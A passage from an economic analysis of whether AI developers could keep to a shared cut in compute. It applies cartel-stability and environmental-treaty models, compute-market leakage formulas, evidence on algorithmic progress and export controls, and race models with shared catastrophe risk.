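*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) is the source of the definition of stability. In its model, firms are identical, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last. The members choose the price that maximizes their joint profit, and outsiders produce until another unit would cost more than that price. An outsider always earns more than a member because it could produce the same amount as a member but chooses a more profitable amount.

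A member's departure lowers the price, which can make leaving unprofitable. With a finite number of firms, some stable agreement always exists. One way to find it is to start with one firm and add others for as long as the next one gains by joining. At that point, the last firm to join has no reason to leave, and the next has no reason to enter. If firms are so small that one departure has no effect on the price, no agreement is stable.

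A stable agreement may still achieve little. In an example by d'Aspremont and colleagues, only agreements of exactly three firms are stable in an industry of four or more firms. With ten firms, a three-firm agreement would reduce total output by only about 2%, while an agreement of all ten would reduce it by a third. Bos and Harrington criticize this kind of model for assuming that members keep to the most profitable price, without testing whether they would cheat.

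Research on environmental treaties arrives at similar numbers without a price effect. Suppose each of ten countries can reduce pollution by some amount q at a cost of q²/2, and every unit that anyone removes is worth 1 to each country. On its own, a country removes one unit. In a treaty with m members, each member also counts the benefit to the other members and removes m units. The advantage of staying in the treaty over leaving it is then

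(m − 1)(3 − m)/2,

which is negative as soon as there are more than three members. The ten countries would remove 100 units if all of them cooperated and 10 if none did. With a treaty of three, they remove 16. Outsiders in this example don't expand to offset the members' efforts, so leakage is zero, but the temptation to let others do the work is enough to keep the treaty small.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that treaties that no outside party can enforce do little when many countries share the resource. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, describe what Barrett called the paradox of cooperation, in which stable treaties are either small or, if large, add little to what countries would have done anyway.

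### When payments enlarge the membership

If countries differ only in their costs, or only in how much they benefit, and don't pay each other, the stable treaty usually has fewer than three members, as Finus and McGinty show. A cost-saving treaty assigns most of the work to members with low costs, and some of them would do better outside. But when the countries that benefit most can also cut most cheaply, they do most of the work, the others give up little by joining, and even a treaty of all countries can be stable without payments. If the countries that benefit most instead have high costs, a stable treaty can't have more than three members, according to the summary in Li (2021), *A comment on ‘the anti-paradox of cooperation’*.

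Payments can reverse the effect of inequality. Suppose one country values each unit of reduced pollution at 10, four others value it at 1, and all five have the same costs as before. Without payments, no treaty is stable. Any treaty that includes the first country requires so much of the others that they would leave, and if some of the others formed a treaty alone, the first country would want to join.

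In a treaty of all five countries, each removes 14 units. The first country's net benefit is 602, and it would get 210 if it left. Each of the other four has a net benefit of −28 and would get 52.5 by leaving, so a payment of 80.5 to each is just enough to keep them in. The first country pays 322 in total and keeps 280, which is more than the 210 it would get outside. Total reductions rise from 14 units without a treaty to 70 with it.

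Payments can hold a treaty together only if the members' total benefit is at least the sum of what each would get if it alone left. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* (Colmer, 2011) describes a rule for dividing that total, in which every member receives what it would get outside plus a share of whatever is left over. In the paper's numerical exercises, participation under this rule rose with inequality. Schemes that pay members according to their contribution can break up a treaty that would otherwise have lasted, because the member that contributes most isn't necessarily the one that would do best outside.

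McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated 20 unequal countries that trade pollution permits. In his simulations, stable treaties could close 47% of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5% when the countries were equal. Measured in payoffs, they closed 72% of the gap, compared with 9%.

Payments don't help in the five-firm market, however. The two members would like the firm with 30 units to join, because the three together would earn 1,225. They could give it the 600 that it earns outside and keep 625 for themselves, up from their current 400. But either large firm could then leave. If the firms are patient, the one with 40 units would earn 600 by leaving and the one with 45 about 563. What the three firms could each earn outside adds up to 1,763, so no division of 1,225 can give every firm at least that much.

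A larger quota has the same problem as a payment. It would also have to give the third firm about half of the members' sales, although the firm owns only a quarter of their capacity. Bos and Harrington consider quotas of this kind unrealistic. They also argue that once members offer one firm special terms, the others may ask to renegotiate theirs, which could end the agreement.

Whether payments can bring more AI developers into a shared cut depends on why developers want the cut. If some of them, or their governments, value lower risk far more than others do, they may gain enough to pay the rest to join. If the benefit is mainly a higher price, each developer has a good reason to stay out while the others cut.

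Some developers may regard slower progress as a loss, such as a challenger that expects to overtake the leader. *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2023) models groups in which some participants want more of something and others want less. An agreement that includes everyone is stable in this model unless the participants are nearly identical, mainly because it spares them a wasteful contest. Developers that lobby for and against a slowdown might similarly save money by agreeing. But the result depends on particular cost and benefit functions, and a challenger that expects to win the race would lose much more by agreeing than it would save on lobbying.

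### Participation clauses and penalties

A minimum-participation clause lets an agreement take effect only when enough parties have joined. The threshold can be a number of parties, a share of total capacity or a list of particular firms. The clause is meant to make the agreement depend on each firm it needs. If the agreement in the five-firm market needs the three largest firms to take effect, the firm with 30 units gets 320 by joining and nothing by staying outside, so it joins.

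But the other two firms may not want to carry out the threat. If the third firm refuses, they earn nothing by abandoning the plan but could earn 400 by going ahead without that firm. A firm that foresees this will refuse and wait for them to drop the clause. One of Barrett's two 1994 models accounts for this problem by allowing only punishments that the parties would not agree to call off when the time came, and its conclusions are as pessimistic as the other model's.

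If a clause says the cut takes effect only once every developer signs, it gives each of them a veto. This does no harm if they all prefer the agreement to unrestricted competition, but a developer that prefers to compete could prevent everyone else's cut by not signing.

The other method is to make staying outside less attractive. In the example, the firm with 30 units would join if a penalty cost it more than 280 per period, which is a little over 9 for each unit it sells, or nearly half the price. Governments could impose such a charge on AI services from outsiders, or refuse them access to the market or to chips. If the members organized a boycott, they would probably break antitrust law unless a government had authorized it.

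Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, for example through trade restrictions, but warns that strong restrictions "may lack credibility and legitimacy". The threat to impose them is less credible because they also hurt the country that imposes them, whose businesses lose a cheaper supplier. Outsiders may consider the penalty illegitimate because they never agreed to the limit, and may see it as established firms trying to protect their position. In AI, a charge on paid services would also have little effect on a developer that publishes its weights.

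### How much one small outsider matters

The five-firm example probably exaggerates how quickly AI outsiders could replace the members' output, because its outsiders have spare capacity and a product as good as the members'. A developer that already uses all its chips can't immediately serve more customers, and some buyers would not accept a weaker model. Leakage would then be small at first and grow as changes in chip prices let the outsiders obtain more chips.

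If the harm depends on the total amount of compute or output, a small outsider can do little to undo a cut. The smallest firm in the example adds only about 3 units, or 8% of what the members give up. Members could leave it out and save the cost of bringing it in. Many small outsiders together would still matter. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute in 2025.

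If a single sufficiently advanced model could cause the catastrophe, the risk depends on the developer that restrains itself least. The Chinese developers show that an outsider can stay close behind the members with far less compute. The market model predicts that small firms will stay outside because their membership barely affects the price, but such a firm may still be able to train a dangerous model.

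In economics, a weakest-link good is one whose benefit depends on the lowest contribution, such as a dyke that protects an area only as well as its lowest section. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, show that identical participants don't need an agreement to provide such a good, since they would all choose the same level anyway. If participants differ, an agreement improves on separate action only if it includes the least willing one. That participant loses by joining, so no such agreement is stable without payments.

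Suppose three developers value each unit of the lowest level of restraint among them at 1, 4 and 7, and keeping to a level q costs each of them q²/2. The first would choose a level of 1, and the others would gain nothing by going further, because the first one's models would remain just as dangerous. Their combined gain is largest if all three keep to a level of 4. Compared with a level of 1, this would leave the first developer 4.5 worse off, the second 4.5 better off and the third 13.5 better off. If the third pays the first 5, none of them can do better by leaving.

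Caparrós and Finus prove that, with suitable payments, unequal participants always have at least one stable agreement that improves on no cooperation. For AI, though, the agreement would have to include every developer capable of building the dangerous model, and that group grows as chips and training methods improve. Paying the least willing developer also gives others a reason to appear unwilling, or to start a project so that someone will pay them to slow it down.

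## How the chip market and better algorithms offset a compute cut

Outsiders can gain from a compute cut even if they win no customers from the members, because the chips that members stop using may become available at a lower price. Better algorithms can also make up for some of the missing compute, and both members and outsiders can use them.

### Where the unused compute goes

A developer that has to train less can use its spare chips to serve customers, leave them idle or lease them to someone else.

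A developer with unmet demand can serve more customers even with hardware that is poorly suited to training. SpaceX had planned to train its Grok models on three connected sites, including its Colossus 1 data centre. But according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ifeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), the network between the sites was too slow, and Colossus 1 contained several generations of chips, so the fast ones would have had to wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that the site works well enough for answering customers' requests, which is Anthropic's main use of it.

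Leaving chips idle is expensive. An index of actual rental deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the owner of 100,000 idle H100s would forgo about $2.4 billion a year in rent. Leasing them even at a steep discount would be better, because electricity costs far less than the rental price. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of power per processor, which would cost about 14 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A renter with a non-cancellable contract would also want to sublet, if the contract and the rules of the cut allow it.

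Unused chips can reach a competitor quickly. According to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*, SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026 after moving its own training to a newer site, and Anthropic was due to have Colossus 1's more than 220,000 processors within a month. Anthropic responded by doubling the usage limits on paid plans for its coding tool. SpaceX was not under a compute limit, but a member of a shared cut would have the same reason to lease out chips it wasn't using. If members may trade their compute allowances, some chips will go to other members, but the rest can still reach outsiders.

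### The leakage formula

Suppose the world uses 100 units of compute, 70 by members and 30 by outsiders. The members then agree to use 8 fewer units and release the chips. The rental price falls until the increase in outsiders' use and the decrease in supply add up to 8 units.

If outsiders' demand has an elasticity of 1, each 1% fall in the price raises their use by 0.3 units. If supply has an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall reduces supply by 0.5 units. Each 1% fall therefore closes 0.8 units of the 8-unit gap, so the price has to fall by 10%. Outsiders then use 3 more units and suppliers provide 5 fewer, so leakage is 3/8, or 37.5%.

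In general, let w be the outsiders' share of demand, E the elasticity of their demand and S the elasticity of supply. If members release c percent of the world's compute, the price falls by c/(wE + S) percent and outsiders' use rises by wE times that amount, so

leakage = wE / (wE + S).

| Outsiders' share (w) | Demand elasticity (E) | Fixed supply (S = 0) | S = 0.5 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
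| 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100% | 37.5% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 100% | 55% | 23% |

The rows with a share of 0.5 are closer to a cut among the five largest US developers.

The formula is accurate for small changes and covers only the compute that members release. If members left half of their unused chips idle, leakage in the first example would fall from 37.5% to about 19%. The formula also leaves out the higher prices outsiders could charge if members sold fewer services, which would make outsiders want more chips.

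Most of the leaked compute might go to harmless uses. Suppose members use 50 units, outsiders training advanced models use 5, and everyone else, including companies that run recommender systems, uses 45. With a demand elasticity of 1 for all outsiders and a supply elasticity of 0.5, half of the members' cut leaks, but only 5% of the cut goes to outsiders training advanced models. Even with fixed supply, they would get only 10%. They would get more if they responded to the price more strongly than other buyers. If their elasticity were 4, they would get 17% at a supply elasticity of 0.5.

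### Shortages and the long run

Soon after a cut, the supply of compute is almost fixed because the chips already exist and their owners will lease them at any price above the running cost. Other users therefore take up nearly all the released compute. The chips also last for years. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January.

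Over a longer period, lower prices discourage companies from making chips and building data centres. Memory makers, for instance, have shifted production towards AI hardware and could shift some of it back. But demand also becomes more elastic, as customers design products around cheaper compute. Leakage falls only if the elasticity of supply rises proportionally more than that of demand. If outsiders have 30% of demand, and the demand elasticity rises from 0.5 to 1.2 while the supply elasticity rises from 0.1 to 2, leakage falls from 60% to 15%. If both elasticities doubled, it would stay at 60%.

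Prices in 2026 suggest a shortage. Asianet Newsable cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. The size of the increase is uncertain. udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports another data company's count, in which the B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. For the H100, the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, compared with the $2.74 that customers paid in the index of actual deals.

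During a shortage, rents can fall a long way before anyone builds fewer data centres. Suppose rents in the 100-unit market could fall by 40% with no effect on supply. Outsiders would take up 12 more units as rents fell that far, so if members gave up 12 units, all 12 would leak. If members gave up 20 units, and supply responded as before once rents had fallen by 40%, outsiders would take those 12 units plus 3 of the remaining 8. Leakage would then be 15/20, or 75%.

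Sellers may also ration compute instead of raising the price. Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026, but in the spring it was on course for 80-fold growth, and its customers complained about usage limits and outages, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. If outsiders have similar queues of customers, they will take all the compute the members release without any fall in price, so leakage will be 100% until the queues are gone.

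An outsider that can't get enough electricity gains nothing from cheaper chips alone, but it can lease a member's whole data centre, which already has power, transformers and cooling. Tom's Hardware reports that new data centres can take years to build and that utilities struggle to supply them, which makes a finished site especially valuable.

If many machines are already idle, released chips may sit idle too. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) describes a sudden rise in demand on vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, after a new cryptocurrency made mining profitable on cheap GPU models. The share of these GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median price rose by 38%. Use grew by about 65%, which implies a supply elasticity of roughly 1.7 while idle machines were available. That market is tiny, with about 2,000 cheap machines. Rents for data-centre chips also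 rose by 15% in the same period, so mining was probably not the only cause of the increase.

### How strongly demand responds to price

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, know of no estimate of the demand elasticity for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training and running AI models. The nearest estimates are for general cloud computing. Hull and Sattath list an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, values between 0.63 and 0.94 from a 2026 paper, and about 0.5 from a 2025 paper. The 1.2 figure comes from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016), which also found that purchases and rentals of whole servers hardly responded to price.

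*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of how demand for AI services responds to price. It uses daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model. When a company charged 1% more for a model, it sold about 1.1% fewer tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Total demand must respond less than this, because many of the lost customers only switched to another seller of the same model. OpenRouter's software also chooses sellers partly by price, so customers may not have chosen some of these switches themselves. But Demirer and colleagues expect a larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use AI.

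The response to chip prices is probably weaker still, because chips are only part of the cost of a token. If chips make up 60% of that cost and sellers pass on the whole saving, a 10% fall in chip rents makes tokens 6% cheaper. A token elasticity of 1 then corresponds to a chip elasticity of 0.6.

Other papers rely on assumptions. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that compute is a small part of the value of AI services. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects an elasticity above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds that cheap tokens encourage developers to build AI agents that use more tokens per task, which would make demand more elastic in the long run.

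None of these studies estimates the supply elasticity of AI chips, which affects leakage even more than the demand elasticity does. If the outsiders' share and the supply elasticity keep their values from the first example, leakage is between 11% and 42% for demand elasticities from 0.2 to 1.2. If supply is fixed, leakage is 100% at any of those demand elasticities.

### Owners, renters, state laboratories and open-weight developers

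These estimates don't distinguish between kinds of developer, whose responses to a lower price probably differ.

For a company that owns its chips, the cost of using one is the rent it gives up. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a filing cited in Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). That is about $8,400 a month for each GPU. According to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), SpaceX now makes more than half its money from leasing compute to those two companies. If rents fell, SpaceX would have more reason to use the chips for its own models, but an owner that never considers leasing would hardly react.

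SpaceX might get Colossus 1 back from Anthropic if Anthropic joined a shared cut and SpaceX did not. Anthropic initially committed to only six months, according to Huxiu, and SpaceX can end the lease with enough notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company may need to take the capacity back if compute becomes extremely scarce.

A developer that rents its chips reacts more directly. If its budget is fixed, a 10% fall in price lets it use about 11% more compute. Long contracts don't change this much, because any chips beyond those they cover still rent at the current price. But contracts do affect how much money the developer has left. In August, customers that signed at fixed prices before the 2026 increase were paying less than the market price, but if rents fell, those with recent contracts would be paying more. Small renters probably have the most to gain from lower rents. The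 New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* notes that large companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while startups have less bargaining power.

How a state-funded laboratory responds depends on how the state pays. If the laboratory receives a fixed sum, it can use more compute when the price falls. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year on compute subsidies for companies that offer large AI models, and that several other Chinese cities have similar programmes. At the October price, Beijing's subsidy would rent about 600 H100s for a year, which is very few by the standards of a leading developer. If a state instead decides how much compute the laboratory should have and pays whatever it costs, a lower price saves public money but doesn't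 add compute.

An open-weight developer may adjust its own training to chip prices much as a closed developer does. But other companies also run its models, and they compete on price. In the OpenRouter data, weighted by use, sellers changed the price of open models in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Cheaper chips would therefore make open models cheaper quite soon. Even so, closed models would probably keep most of their customers. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models supplied about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter although they cost six times as much on average. The original developer may earn nothing when others run its open model, so more use doesn't necessarily pay for its next training run.

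### Better algorithms as a substitute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a developer that halves its training compute can match its earlier models after about seven and a half months, and one that cuts it by 90% can do so after about two years. Its models would still be less capable than they would have been without the cut, because its algorithms would have improved anyway. A fixed ceiling on the size of a training run would also become less strict every year. To stop the best permitted model from improving, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling by about two thirds annually.

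Researchers also need compute to develop better algorithms, so a cut may slow this progress. If research compute were also halved and Gan's exponent of one half applied to algorithms, the annual gain would fall from a factor of 3 to about 2.2. The developer would then need nearly eleven months to match its earlier models.

Barnett tried to find out how much compute such research takes. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) that went into two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP used in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same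 calculation, although testing some of them required many chips.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under different compute caps. One cap limited total FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and another limited researchers to the capacity of eight H100s. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either cap. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

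The study may understate the effect of a cap. Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, and they often need much more compute to check that an idea works in a large model. The list also leaves out innovations from closed laboratories and all innovations in later stages of training. It gives each innovation equal weight, so half of them could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

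On the other hand, the researchers were not working under a cap. If they had been, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner or looked for ideas that take less compute to test. However, a cap may matter more in future, because the FLOP used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need the capacity of about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would be far below what leading developers have, and it could slow research.

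Better algorithms also change how much compute developers want. If an improvement halves the compute needed for each token and the price falls in proportion, total compute use drops by about 19% with a demand elasticity of 0.7 and grows by about 15% with an elasticity of 1.2. In the second case, each improvement would make the quotas more restrictive and give members more reason to defect.

### Export controls as a test

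Barnett expects US export controls on chips to have little effect on how fast Chinese developers improve their algorithms, because they have more than enough hardware for the kind of research he studied. China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents are thousands of times what a typical innovation in 2028 would require by his estimate.

The Chinese lag of about six and a half months is surprisingly short, given the sixteenfold gap in training compute. If each year the American leaders' training compute grows three- or fourfold and better algorithms triple what they can do with each FLOP, their effective compute grows nine- to twelvefold a year, or three- to fourfold in six and a half months. This leaves a factor of four or five in the compute gap that the lag doesn't account for.

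Several things could account for the difference. Chinese developers may have more efficient algorithms, or they may concentrate their compute on fewer projects while American companies duplicate one another's work. Benchmarks may also make the Chinese models look closer to the leaders than they are. Followers can also copy other developers' innovations. Of the 17 that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and took twelve from elsewhere. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, saves compute too, and Chinese developers may not be the only ones that use it. Huxiu relays an allegation that xAI, the developer of Grok, trained a coding model on the answers of Anthropic's Claude for months and that its engineers kept using Claude after Anthropic cut off their access.

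Copying works best while the leaders keep advancing. If a shared cut slowed them down, outsiders would have weaker models to distil and perhaps less published research to use. Chinese developers might therefore progress more slowly if the leaders were limited as well.

The controls still hurt Chinese developers, as Zhipu AI's postponed releases suggest. A developer may need only a few chips to find a better algorithm, but it needs many more to train a large model with it and serve millions of customers. The controls may not reduce the world's total compute, however, because when chips are scarce, other buyers take the ones that Chinese companies are barred from buying.

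## Competing for first place while sharing the danger

In a race, a developer's profit depends on its rank, whereas in the markets described so far it depended on how much the developer sold and at what price. The first developer to reach an important capability may win most of the customers and investors, while one that arrives slightly later gets much less, even with a model that is nearly as good. If all developers slow down in proportion, they keep their ranking and save what they would have spent on keeping up with each other.

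### An equal cut in a contest

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. A unit of effort costs the stronger developer 1 and the weaker developer 2. If their efforts are x and y, their payoffs are

100x/(x + y) − x for the stronger developer and 100y/(x + y) − 2y for the weaker.

Each developer adds effort until another unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. For the stronger developer this means 100y/(x + y)² = 1, and for the weaker 100x/(x + y)² = 2. Dividing one equation by the other gives x = 2y, and substituting this back gives efforts of 22.2 and 11.1. The stronger developer wins two times out of three. The expected payoffs are 44.4 and 11.1, and the remaining 44.4 of the prize is spent on effort.

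If both developers halve their effort, their odds don't change and each saves 11.1, which raises the payoffs to 55.6 and 22.2. Both would also prefer the deepest possible cut, because every further equal cut saves them money without affecting their chances. In the output market, by contrast, each firm preferred a different depth.

A developer with unit cost c whose rival makes effort z does best by choosing an effort of √(100z/c) − z, which earns it (10 − √(cz))². If the weaker developer keeps to its halved effort of 5.6, the stronger one can raise its own from 11.1 to 18.0 and earn 58.4. If the stronger developer keeps to 11.1, the weaker one can go from 5.6 to 12.5 and earn 27.9. The critical discount factors are therefore

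(58.4 − 55.6)/(58.4 − 44.4) = 0.20 for the stronger developer and (27.9 − 22.2)/(27.9 − 11.1) = 0.34 for the weaker.

| Equal cut in effort | Threshold, stronger developer | Threshold, weaker developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.61 |

In the contest, the weaker developer is more tempted to cheat at every depth of cut, whereas in the three-firm output example the low-cost firm was the most tempted for all but the smallest cuts. The order reverses because both developers in the contest lose the same amount per period if the agreement collapses, but the weaker one gains about twice as much by cheating. Defecting from the 50% cut raises its chance of winning from 33% to 53%, while the stronger developer's chance would rise only from 67% to 76%.

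Deep cuts are also easier to keep in this contest than in the output market, where a 50% cut already raised the low-cost firm's threshold to 1. But the example assumes a new prize in every period, as when developers compete each year for the same large customers, so its thresholds don't apply to a race that a single victory settles. It also assumes that developers save money by reducing effort. A developer with compute contracts it can't cancel would save little by complying and could cheat at almost no extra cost.

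### Adding a danger that everyone shares

In the contest, racing only wastes money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the possibility that racing ends in a catastrophe for all developers. The model follows three identical developers through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, uses another 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. The model doesn't count income from customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and the elasticity of research with respect to compute is one half, as in Gan's earlier paper.

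The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and part from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. Safety research lowers both, and a year of research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. With more time, developers know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer at that level.

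A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each receives a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by about 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of both rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period. If all three developers delay together, their odds of finishing first don't change, and the only loss is that the rewards come later. Gan sets this loss at r = 0.25% a month. A shared rule that maximizes the developers' joint payoff would therefore add delay until V fell to 0.25%.

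A developer that delays alone removes only its own share of the hazard, V/N if there are N developers, and its chance of winning the prize falls. It accepts another month only if

V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N, which is the same as V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1).

Here κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π, set at 0.5, is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, V must be at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

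| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it causes | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage in arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

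Developers move faster when racing than under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the part of the hazard that falls on the others. Gan measures the importance of the contest by removing it from the model. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making developers count all the hazard they cause closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other: a developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

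Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing developers use half their compute for research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race this fast, not whether they would. When the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the 50% share, because developers would use more than half their compute for research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10%, though those answers don't assume such a rapid takeoff.

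The common rule is also far stricter than most proposals for pacing. It cuts capability research to about a thousandth of its racing level, and developers still finish mainly because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Halving research instead would extend the takeoff period from 18 months to 22. The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

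### More developers, one that holds back, and shared findings

In Gan's model, each additional developer makes the others race harder, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each bears a smaller share of the hazard. Two developers would use 11% of their compute for research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four would use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% probability. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, they may devote less compute to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five developers.

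One developer achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. The rivals slow down because, with one competitor nearly out of the race, they are more likely to win and have less to gain from extra speed. If the prize were smaller, they could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

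Devoting more compute to safety doesn't slow the race either. If developers had to use 25% of their compute for safety instead of 5%, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 to have the same limitation.

The race slows down if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's research speeds up all the others, so each has to weigh the whole hazard against its own benefit from finishing sooner. In the model, developers then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without any agreement. Openness in practice would be much less complete. A developer that publishes its weights some months after finishing a model keeps its head start for those months, and it may never publish its research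 methods. Published findings also help foreign developers, an effect the model leaves out.

### When the developers are not alike

Gan's formula for arrival dates also gives a rough estimate of how the same percentage cut would affect developers of different sizes. With his numbers, if a developer takes T months to finish, 2^(T/12) − 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of its research compute. If the leader needs 18 months, a follower with 37% of its compute needs 24. That percentage is close to the ratio between SpaceXAI and OpenAI in Epoch AI's estimates. If both developers halve their research compute, they need 22.1 and 28.7 months, so the lead grows from 6 months to 6.6. If both cut it by 90%, the lead grows to about 7.5 months, and the leader's chance of beating this one rival rises from 61% to 64%.

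An equal percentage cut therefore leaves the ranking unchanged but can slightly reduce a follower's chance of winning. The cut did not change the odds in the first contest, because they depended on the ratio of efforts. A follower that cares about its rank might ask for a slightly smaller cut than the leader's.

The size of the lead can also affect how careful the leader is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams differ in capability and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity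 between teams.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 above that of the next team, enmity is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win only by going below 0.3, and would avoid disaster less than 30% of the time. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so it has no reason to cut corners. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to cut corners is its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. If the lead shrank to 0.1, the leader would reduce its safety to 0.2, and the probability of disaster would rise from 40% to 80%.

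Inequality thus makes the race safer in this model, although it made restraint harder in the laboratory markets. A limit that slowed only the leader would have the dangerous side effect of bringing the second team closer, which an equal cut that preserved the gap would avoid. However, the model leaves out agreements and assumes that every unit of safety a team gives up moves it forward by the same amount.

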